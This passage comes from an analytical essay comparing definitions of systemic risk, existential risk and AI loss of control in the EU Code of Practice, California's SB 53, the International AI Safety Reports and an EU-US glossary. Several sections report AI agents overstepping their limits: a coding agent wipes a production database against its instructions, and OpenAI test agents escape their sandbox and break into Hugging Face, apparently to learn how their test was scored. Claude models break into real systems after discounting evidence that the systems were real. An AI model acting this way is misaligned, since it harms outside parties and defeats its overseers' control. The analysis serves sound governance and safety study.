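The EU's vague definition also causes problems. In the collection she wrote with colleagues, the policy researcher Anna Lenhart criticises the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Software was discriminating against people decades before such models existed, so when an advanced model discriminates, it is unclear whether the risk is specific to its advanced capabilities. Lenhart reports that people debated this question throughout work on the Code.

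The Code's final text supports both answers. It lists non-discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for systemic risks, and discriminatory bias as a possible source of such risks. But discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company that considers it can still drop it on the grounds that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Code treats as an essential feature of systemic risk. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

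A very strict reading of the phrase would exclude almost every risk. People made chemical weapons and hacked into power grids before general-purpose models existed, so those risks aren't specific to advanced models either. Since the Code covers both, "specific" must mean something weaker, perhaps that advanced capabilities make the risk substantially greater. Discrimination would then count in some cases and not in others. If an advanced model rejects job applicants from certain postcodes, just as an older program did, it adds no new risk. But if it can work out applicants' ethnicity from small differences in how they write, and rejects some of them for it, its abilities create a danger that the older program didn't pose.

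On this reading, researchers could settle much of the question by testing whether discrimination gets worse, or harder to detect, as models improve. A fairness researcher might still reject the test, because if millions of people use a model exactly as biased as the software it replaced, they suffer just as much as they would from a new kind of bias. The Act's definition partly supports this argument, since it mentions reach as well as capabilities, but reach alone does not meet the specificity requirement.

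Whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk affects who has to act. A developer of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks itself. If discrimination is only a matter for the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, much of the work falls to whoever adapts the model for hiring or welfare decisions. Lenhart gives the example, from Boine and Rolnick, of a teacher who uses a language model to grade students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would take on the legal duties of a provider. Neither knows much about how the model was trained, but the developer can't foresee every way it will be used in classrooms.

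OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the European term "systemic risk" but explains it largely in the words of California's definition of catastrophic risk, which makes sense for a company that has to satisfy both laws. It says that the term "includes" any significant risk the company could foresee of its most advanced models doing severe harm during development, storage or use. "Includes" leaves room for other risks, but only the European definition mentions fundamental rights. European and Californian regulators could therefore both approve of OpenAI's wording while expecting the company to look for different risks.

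### One disaster or many small ones

People usually imagine an existential catastrophe from AI as a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. In its typical form, developers build a system far more intelligent than people and lose control of it, and humanity dies out or never recovers.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and make one another worse. People lose trust in what they read, surveillance spreads, economies become less stable, attackers find more weaknesses to exploit, and governments violate more rights. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but together they weaken society's ability to cope, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

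The same cyberattack can do more harm in a country that is less able to withstand it. Suppose an attack delays the results of an election by a week. In a country that trusts its officials, people grumble and wait. In a country that has had years of convincing fake recordings of its officials, each side may assume that the other is stealing the election, and some people may start to fight.

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ about the causes, but both end in extinction or permanent collapse, so the meaning of "existential" has not widened. The slow decay of courts, newspapers and elections is therefore existential only if it is permanent. If people rebuild those institutions after fifty years, the decay was a terrible loss but not an existential catastrophe. SB 53 would cover at most the final shock, and only if a frontier model caused it in one of the listed ways.

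A sceptic can reply that societies have recovered from long declines, and that decay in some countries need not spread to all. The accumulative hypothesis requires damage to grow faster than people can repair it nearly everywhere. Kasirzadeh could answer that much of the world uses the same few AI models and connected infrastructure, so the same weaknesses could appear in many places at once. Nobody has seen either kind of collapse, so past cases can't settle the matter. The early stages of an accumulative collapse would be easier to observe, through measures of public trust or counts of attacks on power grids. Researchers would still have to explain why those trends should end in permanent ruin.

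Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view could reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who study present harms. If small harms can add up to collapse, then work on disinformation or rights violations also reduces existential risk. This gives alignment researchers a reason to take an interest in such work, but not the same priorities as fairness researchers. A fairness researcher would want to fix a biased mortgage program even if it did nothing to endanger civilisation.

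### Whose existence

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini challenges the usual meaning of existential risk. She is best known for showing that commercial programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), she writes that existential risk makes her think of the "excoded", her term for people whom AI systems are harming now or could soon harm. Hospital triage software that leaves someone without care, or an algorithm that keeps a patient from getting an organ transplant, could kill someone without being superintelligent.

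Buolamwini also argues that concern about hypothetical disasters draws money and lawmakers' attention away from existing harms. The US executive order of October 2023 offers some support. In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society describes how the order created a special category for AI models that could endanger national security, for example by helping with weapons or evading human control. Rights and labour groups complained that the policy dealt with surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers only in its weaker parts. But the order also addressed discrimination outside this category, and Singh thinks the category suited its limited purpose. The government revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about its effect on other work.

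Defenders of the usual meaning reply that if "existential" covers both a refused transplant and the end of humanity, it no longer picks out what is special about extinction. They often cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Many people would think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. "Existential" is a useful word for losing that whole future, and "extinction" can't entirely replace it because it excludes a permanent collapse that some people survive.

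That reply justifies a separate word, but not necessarily a higher priority. How much worse the second war is depends partly on how much people who might never be born matter. In a world of 8 billion, the second war kills about 80 million more people than the first. Someone who gives future people little weight would think that addition horrifying but much smaller than the harm already done, while someone who shares Parfit's view would think it the greatest loss of all.

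If both sides stopped using the word "existential", they could agree that a faulty algorithm can end a patient's life and that humanity could not recover from extinction. They would still disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, how much future people matter, and whether work on one danger takes resources from the other. They might also want to keep using the word because politicians pay attention to it. Kamala Harris drew on its political weight in 2023 when she suggested that losing a healthcare plan is existential for an elderly patient.

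Researchers could check Buolamwini's claim about money and attention without settling who gets to use the word. They could track the budgets of funders and regulators to see whether spending on audits of deployed systems fell where spending on extinction risks grew.

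## Loss of control

People who disagree about how large a catastrophe has to be often agree that one could begin with someone losing control of an AI system. Developers of the most advanced models must assess that risk if they sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and California's list of ways a model can cause a catastrophe includes evading its developer's control. But some people would say a coding assistant is out of control if it deletes the wrong files, while others use the phrase only for a system that nobody on Earth could stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* urges governments and developers to agree on a "clear, shared definition".

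### What the official texts require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. "Reliably" makes the definition broader still, and the Code does not specify how reliable control must be. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) follows its instructions 99 times out of 100, a company that gives it one task a week would hardly notice the failures, but a company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day would see 100 failures daily.

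The first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, defined loss of control much more narrowly. AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, changed the second condition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. If people could stop an AI system only by shutting down a country's power grid, they would have a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control. That would be a loss of control under the 2026 wording but arguably not under the 2025 wording. If nobody knew how to stop a system until someone found an inexpensive fix a week later, the 2025 wording would fit better.

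SB 53 requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", including loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control. If a nurse follows a model's wrong dosage advice and the patient dies, the developer has to decide whether this was a loss of control or an ordinary mistake. Many fatal mistakes would count under a literal reading of the Code's definition, because people could not reliably direct the model, but hardly any would count under the International AI Safety Report's definition.

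The broadest definition of loss of control is in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It covers AI systems that disobey instructions, break rules, change their own safety constraints without permission, go beyond their intended scope, pursue unintended goals or resist oversight. It also covers any system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer could argue that only this last item requires harm, in which case a chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100 would meet the definition. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, so nobody would be punished because the definition is so broad, but the evaluation could be useless.

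| Text | What people lose | Can they recover it? | How capable must the system be? | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not specified | Among the most advanced general-purpose models | Not in the definition, but a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | All control, by anyone | Not by any clear path | General-purpose, with no stated level | No |
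| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | All control, by anyone | At extreme cost or never | General-purpose, and able to undermine human control | No |
| SB 53, incident clause | Not defined | Not specified | A frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Obedience to instructions, rules or intentions | Not specified | Any AI system | Perhaps only if the behaviour is merely unpredictable |

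Researchers disagree even more about capability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the literature for Apollo Research, found that some people connect loss of control with superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also found that some definitions are about control and others about oversight. A manager who watches a machine all day but has no off switch, for example, has oversight without much control.

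### The same words in other fields

Pilots, nuclear engineers and privacy lawyers were using the phrase "loss of control" long before it became common in AI policy. Stix and colleagues report that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. A pilot can lose control in the first sense and recover it within seconds. In the nuclear industry, the phrase can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. People rarely confuse these senses with the AI one, because context makes the meaning clear.

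European data protection law is more likely to cause confusion, because the same AI incident can involve both senses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists "loss of control over their personal data" among the kinds of damage a data breach can cause people. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that even a temporary loss of control can justify compensation if the person proves they suffered damage, however small. A month later Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the loss of control alone, in a case about data outsiders had collected from Facebook.

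In data privacy, losing control can itself be the harm. Under SB 53's clause, loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. If an AI agent copied a database of patient records without permission, a lawyer could say that thousands of patients had lost control of their data. The developer might also have lost control of the agent, but either claim could be true without the other.

### What 130 works describe

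Besides definitions, Stix and colleagues looked at the disasters that researchers have in mind. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and searched them for detailed explanations of how an AI system could cause a bad outcome. They kept a passage if it fitted the definition in the Code, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. This left 40 scenarios. Most of the works did not use the phrase "loss of control", so the classification was largely the reviewers' own.

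They then tried to estimate the damage from each scenario in dollars, using published estimates of similar disasters or their own rough calculations. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for this. Of those 12, four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four involved war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated damage ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

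From these 12 they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack on data of national importance, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
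- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. It includes the four extinction scenarios.

The degrees are meant to reflect severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so their graph cannot separate the two. If an AI system spread across the internet and nobody could remove it, but it did little damage, it would have high persistence and low severity, which doesn't fit naturally into any of the three degrees.

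Their best-known example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. The 2026 wording also excludes it.

But Stix and colleagues do not think the Code's definition should cover the wiped database. They argue that none of the scenarios with cost estimates was that small, and that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The second argument is much stronger. People write detailed scenarios to warn about disasters, so the absence of minor incidents shows little about what the phrase means. The cheapest scenario also cost about 20 times the $1.4 billion limit, so the literature they reviewed cannot show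 that the limit is in the right place.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a second coding agent, at Amazon's cloud business, that had a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Unlike the first agent, it had not clearly broken an instruction, and Bollinger and colleagues write that the system was "working as designed". The incident would still fall under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill if the agent's operators never intended it to go that far.

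They also write that a Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real incidents. Yet the same paper, from June 2026, says they could not test their own methods on real incidents of loss of control "because none have been confirmed". The two statements are consistent because they treat the observatory's cases as precursors to loss of control. Someone who read only one of the statements could conclude that loss of control is common, or that it has never happened.

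### Losing control without an escape

Stix and colleagues left out gradual disempowerment because its outcomes are so uncertain. In this scenario, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025, people could lose their influence over society bit by bit, without any AI system escaping or disobeying. As Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, until humans can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

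The argument is mainly about incentives. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep people in work, and one that relies on an army of citizens has a reason to keep them loyal. If AI systems did most of the work and most of the fighting, a government would lose little by neglecting its people. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that replaced its staff with AI might simply make more money, and one that refused might lose customers to a cheaper rival. Unlike the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the process needs no final shock, and the economy could grow throughout.

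A sceptic can object that people delegate decisions all the time. Airline passengers leave the flying to a pilot, and nobody calls that loss of control. On this view, people who disliked what AI systems were doing could vote, go on strike or switch the systems off. One reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that these powers could weaken too, since a strike works only if an employer needs the strikers. The disagreement is therefore about whether people could still take back what they had handed over. Part of this can be measured, and Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how much influence people have lost.

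Official texts differ on whether loss of control includes the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes it in a footnote and covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the words "no clear path to regaining control" and explicitly includes "passively ceding control".

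Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition word for word but disagrees with the Report about what it covers, counting gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control. This matters in practice because he recommends different responses to different kinds of loss of control. For accidental cases, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. For AI systems that resist human control, he wants planned measures that become more drastic as the danger grows. A reader who took the definition without its footnote, or without Gruetzemacher's categories, would not know which cases to prepare for.

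### What it means to have control

Chin and colleagues complain that most writers on loss of control never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. On their view, control depends on whether people can do what they want, whether or not they command the things around them. For example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a good harvest.

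On one account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of observing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough power and flexibility to cope with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must have compatible goals. A hospital manager who can override an AI scheduling system but receives no reports of its mistakes fails the second requirement, because the manager doesn't know when to use the override.

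This account distinguishes two things that people often confuse, losing control of an AI system and losing control of what they care about. Gradual disempowerment could involve the second without the first. Conversely, if nobody could direct an AI system but it never interfered with food supplies, government or anything else people value, they would still have control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

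The definition's drawback is its breadth, since even a town that can't repair its roads after a flood has lost some control. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control "have existed for a long time", so they want anyone who uses the phrase "loss of control" to specify who has lost control, and at what level. They also mention the objection that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. This objection is less troubling if control comes in degrees. For example, nobody controls the world economy completely, but a government can have less influence over it than ten years ago.

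*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that engineers already use in safety-critical industries. The method treats a system as a loop in which a controller, either a person or a machine, gives commands, a device carries them out, and sensors report the results. Engineers set safety constraints, such as a maximum temperature for a chemical tank. If the system violates a constraint, control has been lost, even if someone regains control a minute later.

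The method is useful for finding causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same approach to examine what would happen if the controller gave a bad command, received false or late information, gave a good command that never arrived, or gave one that arrived but did not have the expected effect. None of these failures requires an AI system to want anything. Barrett and colleagues stress that the whole system may be dangerous even if every AI component works exactly as it was trained to. They do not try to address alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI systems more capable than people.

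Engineers who use this method do not all classify loss of control the same way. Barrett and colleagues describe the usual view, that it creates a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. But they also cite a researcher who considers it a harm in itself, much as European data protection law does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists losing "human agency or control" over a company's own infrastructure or code among the outcomes an AI developer wants to avoid, along with losing revenue and reputation. A developer might tolerate loss of control inside a well-sealed laboratory if it is only a hazard, but if it is a loss in its own right, the developer has failed even if nothing gets out.

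### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

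Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its services.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a setup error had given the models internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

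In November, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further episodes, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It calls these "loss of control" events in which models "acted without human intervention". Taken literally, that description is too broad, because companies sell agents to do exactly that. The plaintiffs presumably mean that nobody had authorised what the models did.

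California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI a few days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also refers to OpenAI's "loss of control", but dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

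### Did anyone lose control?

| Definition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, read literally | Yes | Probably |
| Code of Practice, as Stix and colleagues read it | Probably not | Probably not |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | No | No |
| SB 53, incident clause | Not a reportable loss of control unless someone was hurt | The same |
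| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes |
| Safety engineers' method | Yes | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | OpenAI did, humanity did not | Anthropic did, humanity did not |

The word "ability" in the Code is hard to interpret. OpenAI could presumably have switched its agents off at any time, but according to the complaint it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep still has working brakes. One could say that the driver is still able to stop the car, or that an ability nobody is awake to use is worthless. This ambiguity hardly matters for the break-in, because OpenAI had clearly lost the ability to reliably direct the agents. Safety engineers would point to the missing feedback, whatever they called the result.

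Anthropic's incidents are less clear because the models' task was to break into computer systems, and they did. The testers were mistaken about which systems the models could reach. But if Anthropic is right that the models had evidence that the systems were real and discounted it, a better-behaved model would have stopped. The testers could not rely on the models to stop, so the Code's definition of loss of control probably fits.

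Neither company lost control by the International AI Safety Report's definition, because neither faced an extremely costly or impossible recovery. The 2026 edition, published five months before the attack on Hugging Face, describes present-day misbehaviour as "different" from loss of control and says that current systems do not pose "immediate loss of control risks". The attack can still be evidence about loss of control, which the report says would require systems that can evade oversight and carry out long plans. Hundreds of agents that went unnoticed for days show more of those abilities than the laboratory tests the report could draw on.

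The break-in is weaker evidence about motives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to "reliably predict or steer" a system's behaviour, and the break-in fits that definition. But the paper examines only AI systems that seek power. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. It is alarming that agents would break into another company for such a trivial reason, but doing so is not the same as trying to take over.

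*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, grades warning signs by level instead of drawing a single dividing line. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale. The institute's researchers expect control to be lost gradually. Their approach places the attack on Hugging Face and a takeover by AI on one scale, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats them as different in kind. The single scale will look more plausible if agents in later tests resist shutdown for longer and in more settings.

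### Safety failure, security breach or negligence

Hugging Face suffered a security breach, because something broke into its systems without permission. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a 15-state coalition, also calls the event a security breach. OpenAI could call it a safety failure, because its AI system caused harm in the outside world. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two companies would need to fix different things.

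It is harder to decide whether to treat an AI agent as faulty equipment or as an opponent. No human at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was an accident if only human intentions count. But the Code of Practice lists AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The distinction matters to developers because past failure rates are a better guide to faulty equipment than to an opponent. Which description fits is a factual question about how the agents behave, and the answer may differ between models.

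California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. It is not suing for negligence, which means, roughly, harming someone by failing to take the care one owed them. Yet its complaint contains much that would support a negligence claim, including missed warning signs and poor monitoring. As Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that its practices endangered the public. A court could agree without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent or what loss of control means.

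### Cause, blame and remedy

Some of the disagreement disappears if everyone stops using the phrase "loss of control". OpenAI, Bonta and METR could all agree that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face for about two and a half days without OpenAI's knowledge. If two alignment researchers accept these facts, but one calls the incident loss of control and the other reserves the phrase for catastrophes, they disagree only about what the phrase means.

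The number of incidents in the case may also depend on how "loss of control" is defined. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Part of the gap could exist because OpenAI used a stricter definition in public than it did with the investigators. If it used the same definition, it held back more than 50 incidents. A court could find out by asking for a description of each incident that doesn't use the term.

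The parties also disagree about the cause. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described the problem as "misaligned model activity" and, as Boone reports, said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. California stresses the flawed test environment. These explanations are compatible, since either better-behaved agents or a sound environment might have prevented the escape. Researchers could estimate how much each factor contributed by running several companies' models in the same sealed test.

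Even a complete account of the cause would not settle who was to blame. OpenAI may seem less unusual if every major developer has the same problem, and Anthropic's incidents partly support that argument. But they also suggest that developers should have known the danger, at least once the first cases became known. California states in its complaint both that OpenAI's models do not behave predictably and that the attack was foreseeable. These claims are compatible, because the owner of a vicious dog can't predict whom it will bite but can foresee that it will bite someone. How much care OpenAI owed to outsiders while it tested such models is a legal and moral question.

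Xinhua reports that California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $265,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every user who read a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and asks for court orders requiring it to change its practices. OpenAI says it has already built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It could argue that these measures are enough, while California could reply that a company that failed to notice the attack should not be the only judge of that.

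## How glossaries and codes arrive at one definition

Official definitions of loss of control differ partly because separate groups wrote them. A single group faces the same difficulty when its members use a word differently but have to produce one text. They can choose one meaning, combine the meanings, postpone defining the word, or list every meaning they find.

EU and US officials used the first three methods in one short document. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council was a forum for coordinating policy on trade and technology. Its *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, from December 2022, set out plans to work on "interoperable definitions" of words such as "risk", "harm" and "safety". In 2023, the council's experts published the first edition of a glossary, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which defined 65 terms.

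Their table has columns for the EU definition, the US definition and the final text. In about 40% of the entries, one side's column is blank. "Security", for example, has no EU definition, so the experts had nothing to reconcile. The other entries show what the experts did with two definitions but don't give their reasons.

### Choosing one side

For "safety", the EU column uses Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition, which covers only accidents, such as those that happen when engineers specify the wrong objective. The US column uses a definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification, which requires that AI systems, under defined conditions, do not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". The experts adopted the ISO text unchanged.

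The column headings are misleading. Researchers at American companies and universities wrote the "EU" definition, and the "US" definition comes from international standards bodies. The table therefore roughly compares an early definition from AI safety research with one that a safety engineer would recognise, rather than showing a disagreement between Europe and America about safety.

Someone who read only the final text would not know that the other definition had been considered, or find anything in it about how a system comes to pursue the wrong objective. They could still investigate that as one cause of danger among many, but the definition would not prompt them to.

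The experts did not explain this choice. They generally looked for definitions on which the two sides were already close, and the roadmap called for them to draw on the work of ISO and similar bodies. ISO texts are easier to adopt because experts from many countries have already agreed on them, but that agreement doesn't show that they suit AI better.

The experts also took several definitions, including those of "supervised learning" and "model training", from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI concepts and terminology. One drawback of copying a standard is that the copy stays the same when ISO revises the original. In 2023 the experts used the draft standard's description of an adaptive AI system, but a year later they replaced much of it with a definition based on work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

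Choosing one side's definition can be harmless. For "reliability", the US column had a statistical definition about how close first estimates come to later ones, while the EU column described a system that behaves as expected even with unfamiliar inputs. The experts chose the EU definition, and few people who work on AI will need the US one.

They may have lost more with "attack". The EU column described model inversion, in which someone uses access to a model to work out what was in its training data. The US definition, which became final, covers any action against a learning system "to cause malfunction". If a thief extracts patients' records from a hospital's model and the model keeps working normally, arguably nothing has malfunctioned, so the theft would not be an attack. A security researcher who saw only the final text could not tell that the EU column had described this kind of theft.

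### Joining both sides

The final definition of "trustworthy AI" is mostly the EU's definition followed by the American one. The EU's three components are that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The American list comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by the US standards institute NIST, and includes reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness.

Neither side had to give anything up, but the lists came from documents with different purposes. The European list makes obeying the law part of being trustworthy. The roadmap describes NIST's framework as "law- and regulation-agnostic", because AI policy was still changing. An accurate, safe and fair hiring tool sold without the registration the law requires could have every characteristic on the American list and still fail the European test. It would also fail the joined definition, read literally.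 Someone who saw only that definition would not know that lawfulness came from one side, or that NIST had a reason to leave it out.

The joined definition also doesn't rank its items, which can conflict. To check whether the hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally, the company may have to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, which would give them somewhat less privacy. An American and a European could both endorse the definition and give the company opposite advice about whether to collect the data.

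Sometimes the two halves of an entry describe different things. For "adversarial machine learning", the EU column defined an input designed to fool a model, and the US column defined the practice of building models that resist such inputs. The experts put both into one entry, then kept only the field of study in the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, from 2024.

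### Postponing the word

An annex to the first edition lists 41 "pending" terms, including "artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence", "risk", "harm", "incident" and "misuse". The experts explained that they did not want to interfere while legislatures or other institutions in the EU or the US were still working on these terms.

This was a good reason in 2023. Negotiators in Brussels had not finished the AI Act, and "risk" was one of the terms they added definitions for. If the experts had published their own definition, one side in the negotiations might have quoted it against the other, or the final law might have contradicted it within months.

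The risk-management glossary defined "chatbot" and "scalability" but not "risk", although "risk" and "harm" were among the first words the roadmap had named and the experts' test for including a term was whether it was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI. The list of pending terms also includes "validation", which the same document already defines.

A list of pending terms also doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. EU and US officials may have had nearly identical ideas of risk and only been waiting for a vote, or they may have argued about it and found the legislation a convenient reason to stop. The difference matters to a company that sells in both markets, which could wait in the first case but would need to plan for two definitions in the second.

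In the second edition, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24. Four of the new terms had been pending: "AI system" (which replaced "artificial intelligence"), "life cycle of an AI system", "training data" and "deepfake". The other 37 pending terms, including all five that matter most here, were not among the new terms. Apart from "validation", they still had no definition.

By then the original reason had weakened, at least for "risk", because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, which defines the word. The experts took their definition of "deepfake" from the Act and could have done the same with "risk". Perhaps the American side had no equivalent definition it wanted to put beside the European text, but the experts did not explain why they considered only four terms ready.

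Outsiders could not reopen the question either. When the experts invited comments on the first edition, they set aside any about pending terms. They did publish all the comments they received, so readers can find the objections.

### What silence shows

The invitation was open for four weeks in the autumn of 2023 and drew 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts considered "evidence of an emerging consensus".

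This is weak evidence of consensus. If each of the 34 contributors had commented on two terms picked at random, about 22 of the 65 terms would have received no comments by chance. Real contributors don't choose at random, and some probably commented on many terms, so the calculation doesn't rule out consensus. But a similar number of terms could easily have received no comments without one.

People also stay silent for reasons other than agreement. A fairness researcher with one free afternoon will comment on "discrimination" and leave "transfer learning" to someone else. A lawyer may see no point in correcting a glossary that binds nobody. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which affects what companies have to do, attracted 354 submissions, about ten times as many as the glossary.

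The experts received comments on 41 terms and amended 24 of them, leaving 17 unchanged. "Safety" also stayed the same, but it is unclear from the second edition whether it was one of those 17 or drew no comments at all. Finding out would mean going through the published comments. A better test of consensus would be to give people from several fields the same incidents and ask them to apply the definition. If they sorted the incidents the same way, that would show agreement rather than just a lack of complaints.

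The second edition also omits the separate EU and US columns, which makes it tidier but makes a change in meaning harder to notice. The first edition defined AI bias in terms of errors that "create unfair outcomes". The second defines "bias" as any differential treatment of groups and covers harmful bias in a separate entry. The new definition allows someone to call a system biased without accusing anyone of injustice, which a statistician may find convenient and a fairness researcher might object to. The new entry doesn't mention that unfairness used to be part of the definition.

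The experts wrote in the first edition that they were not aiming for "complete harmonisation or total alignment" between the two legal systems, because different regulatory, social and cultural contexts may need different definitions. They also thought that comparing terminologies could reveal gaps and unnecessary differences. The two columns they later dropped were more useful for that purpose than the final definitions.

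### Listing every meaning

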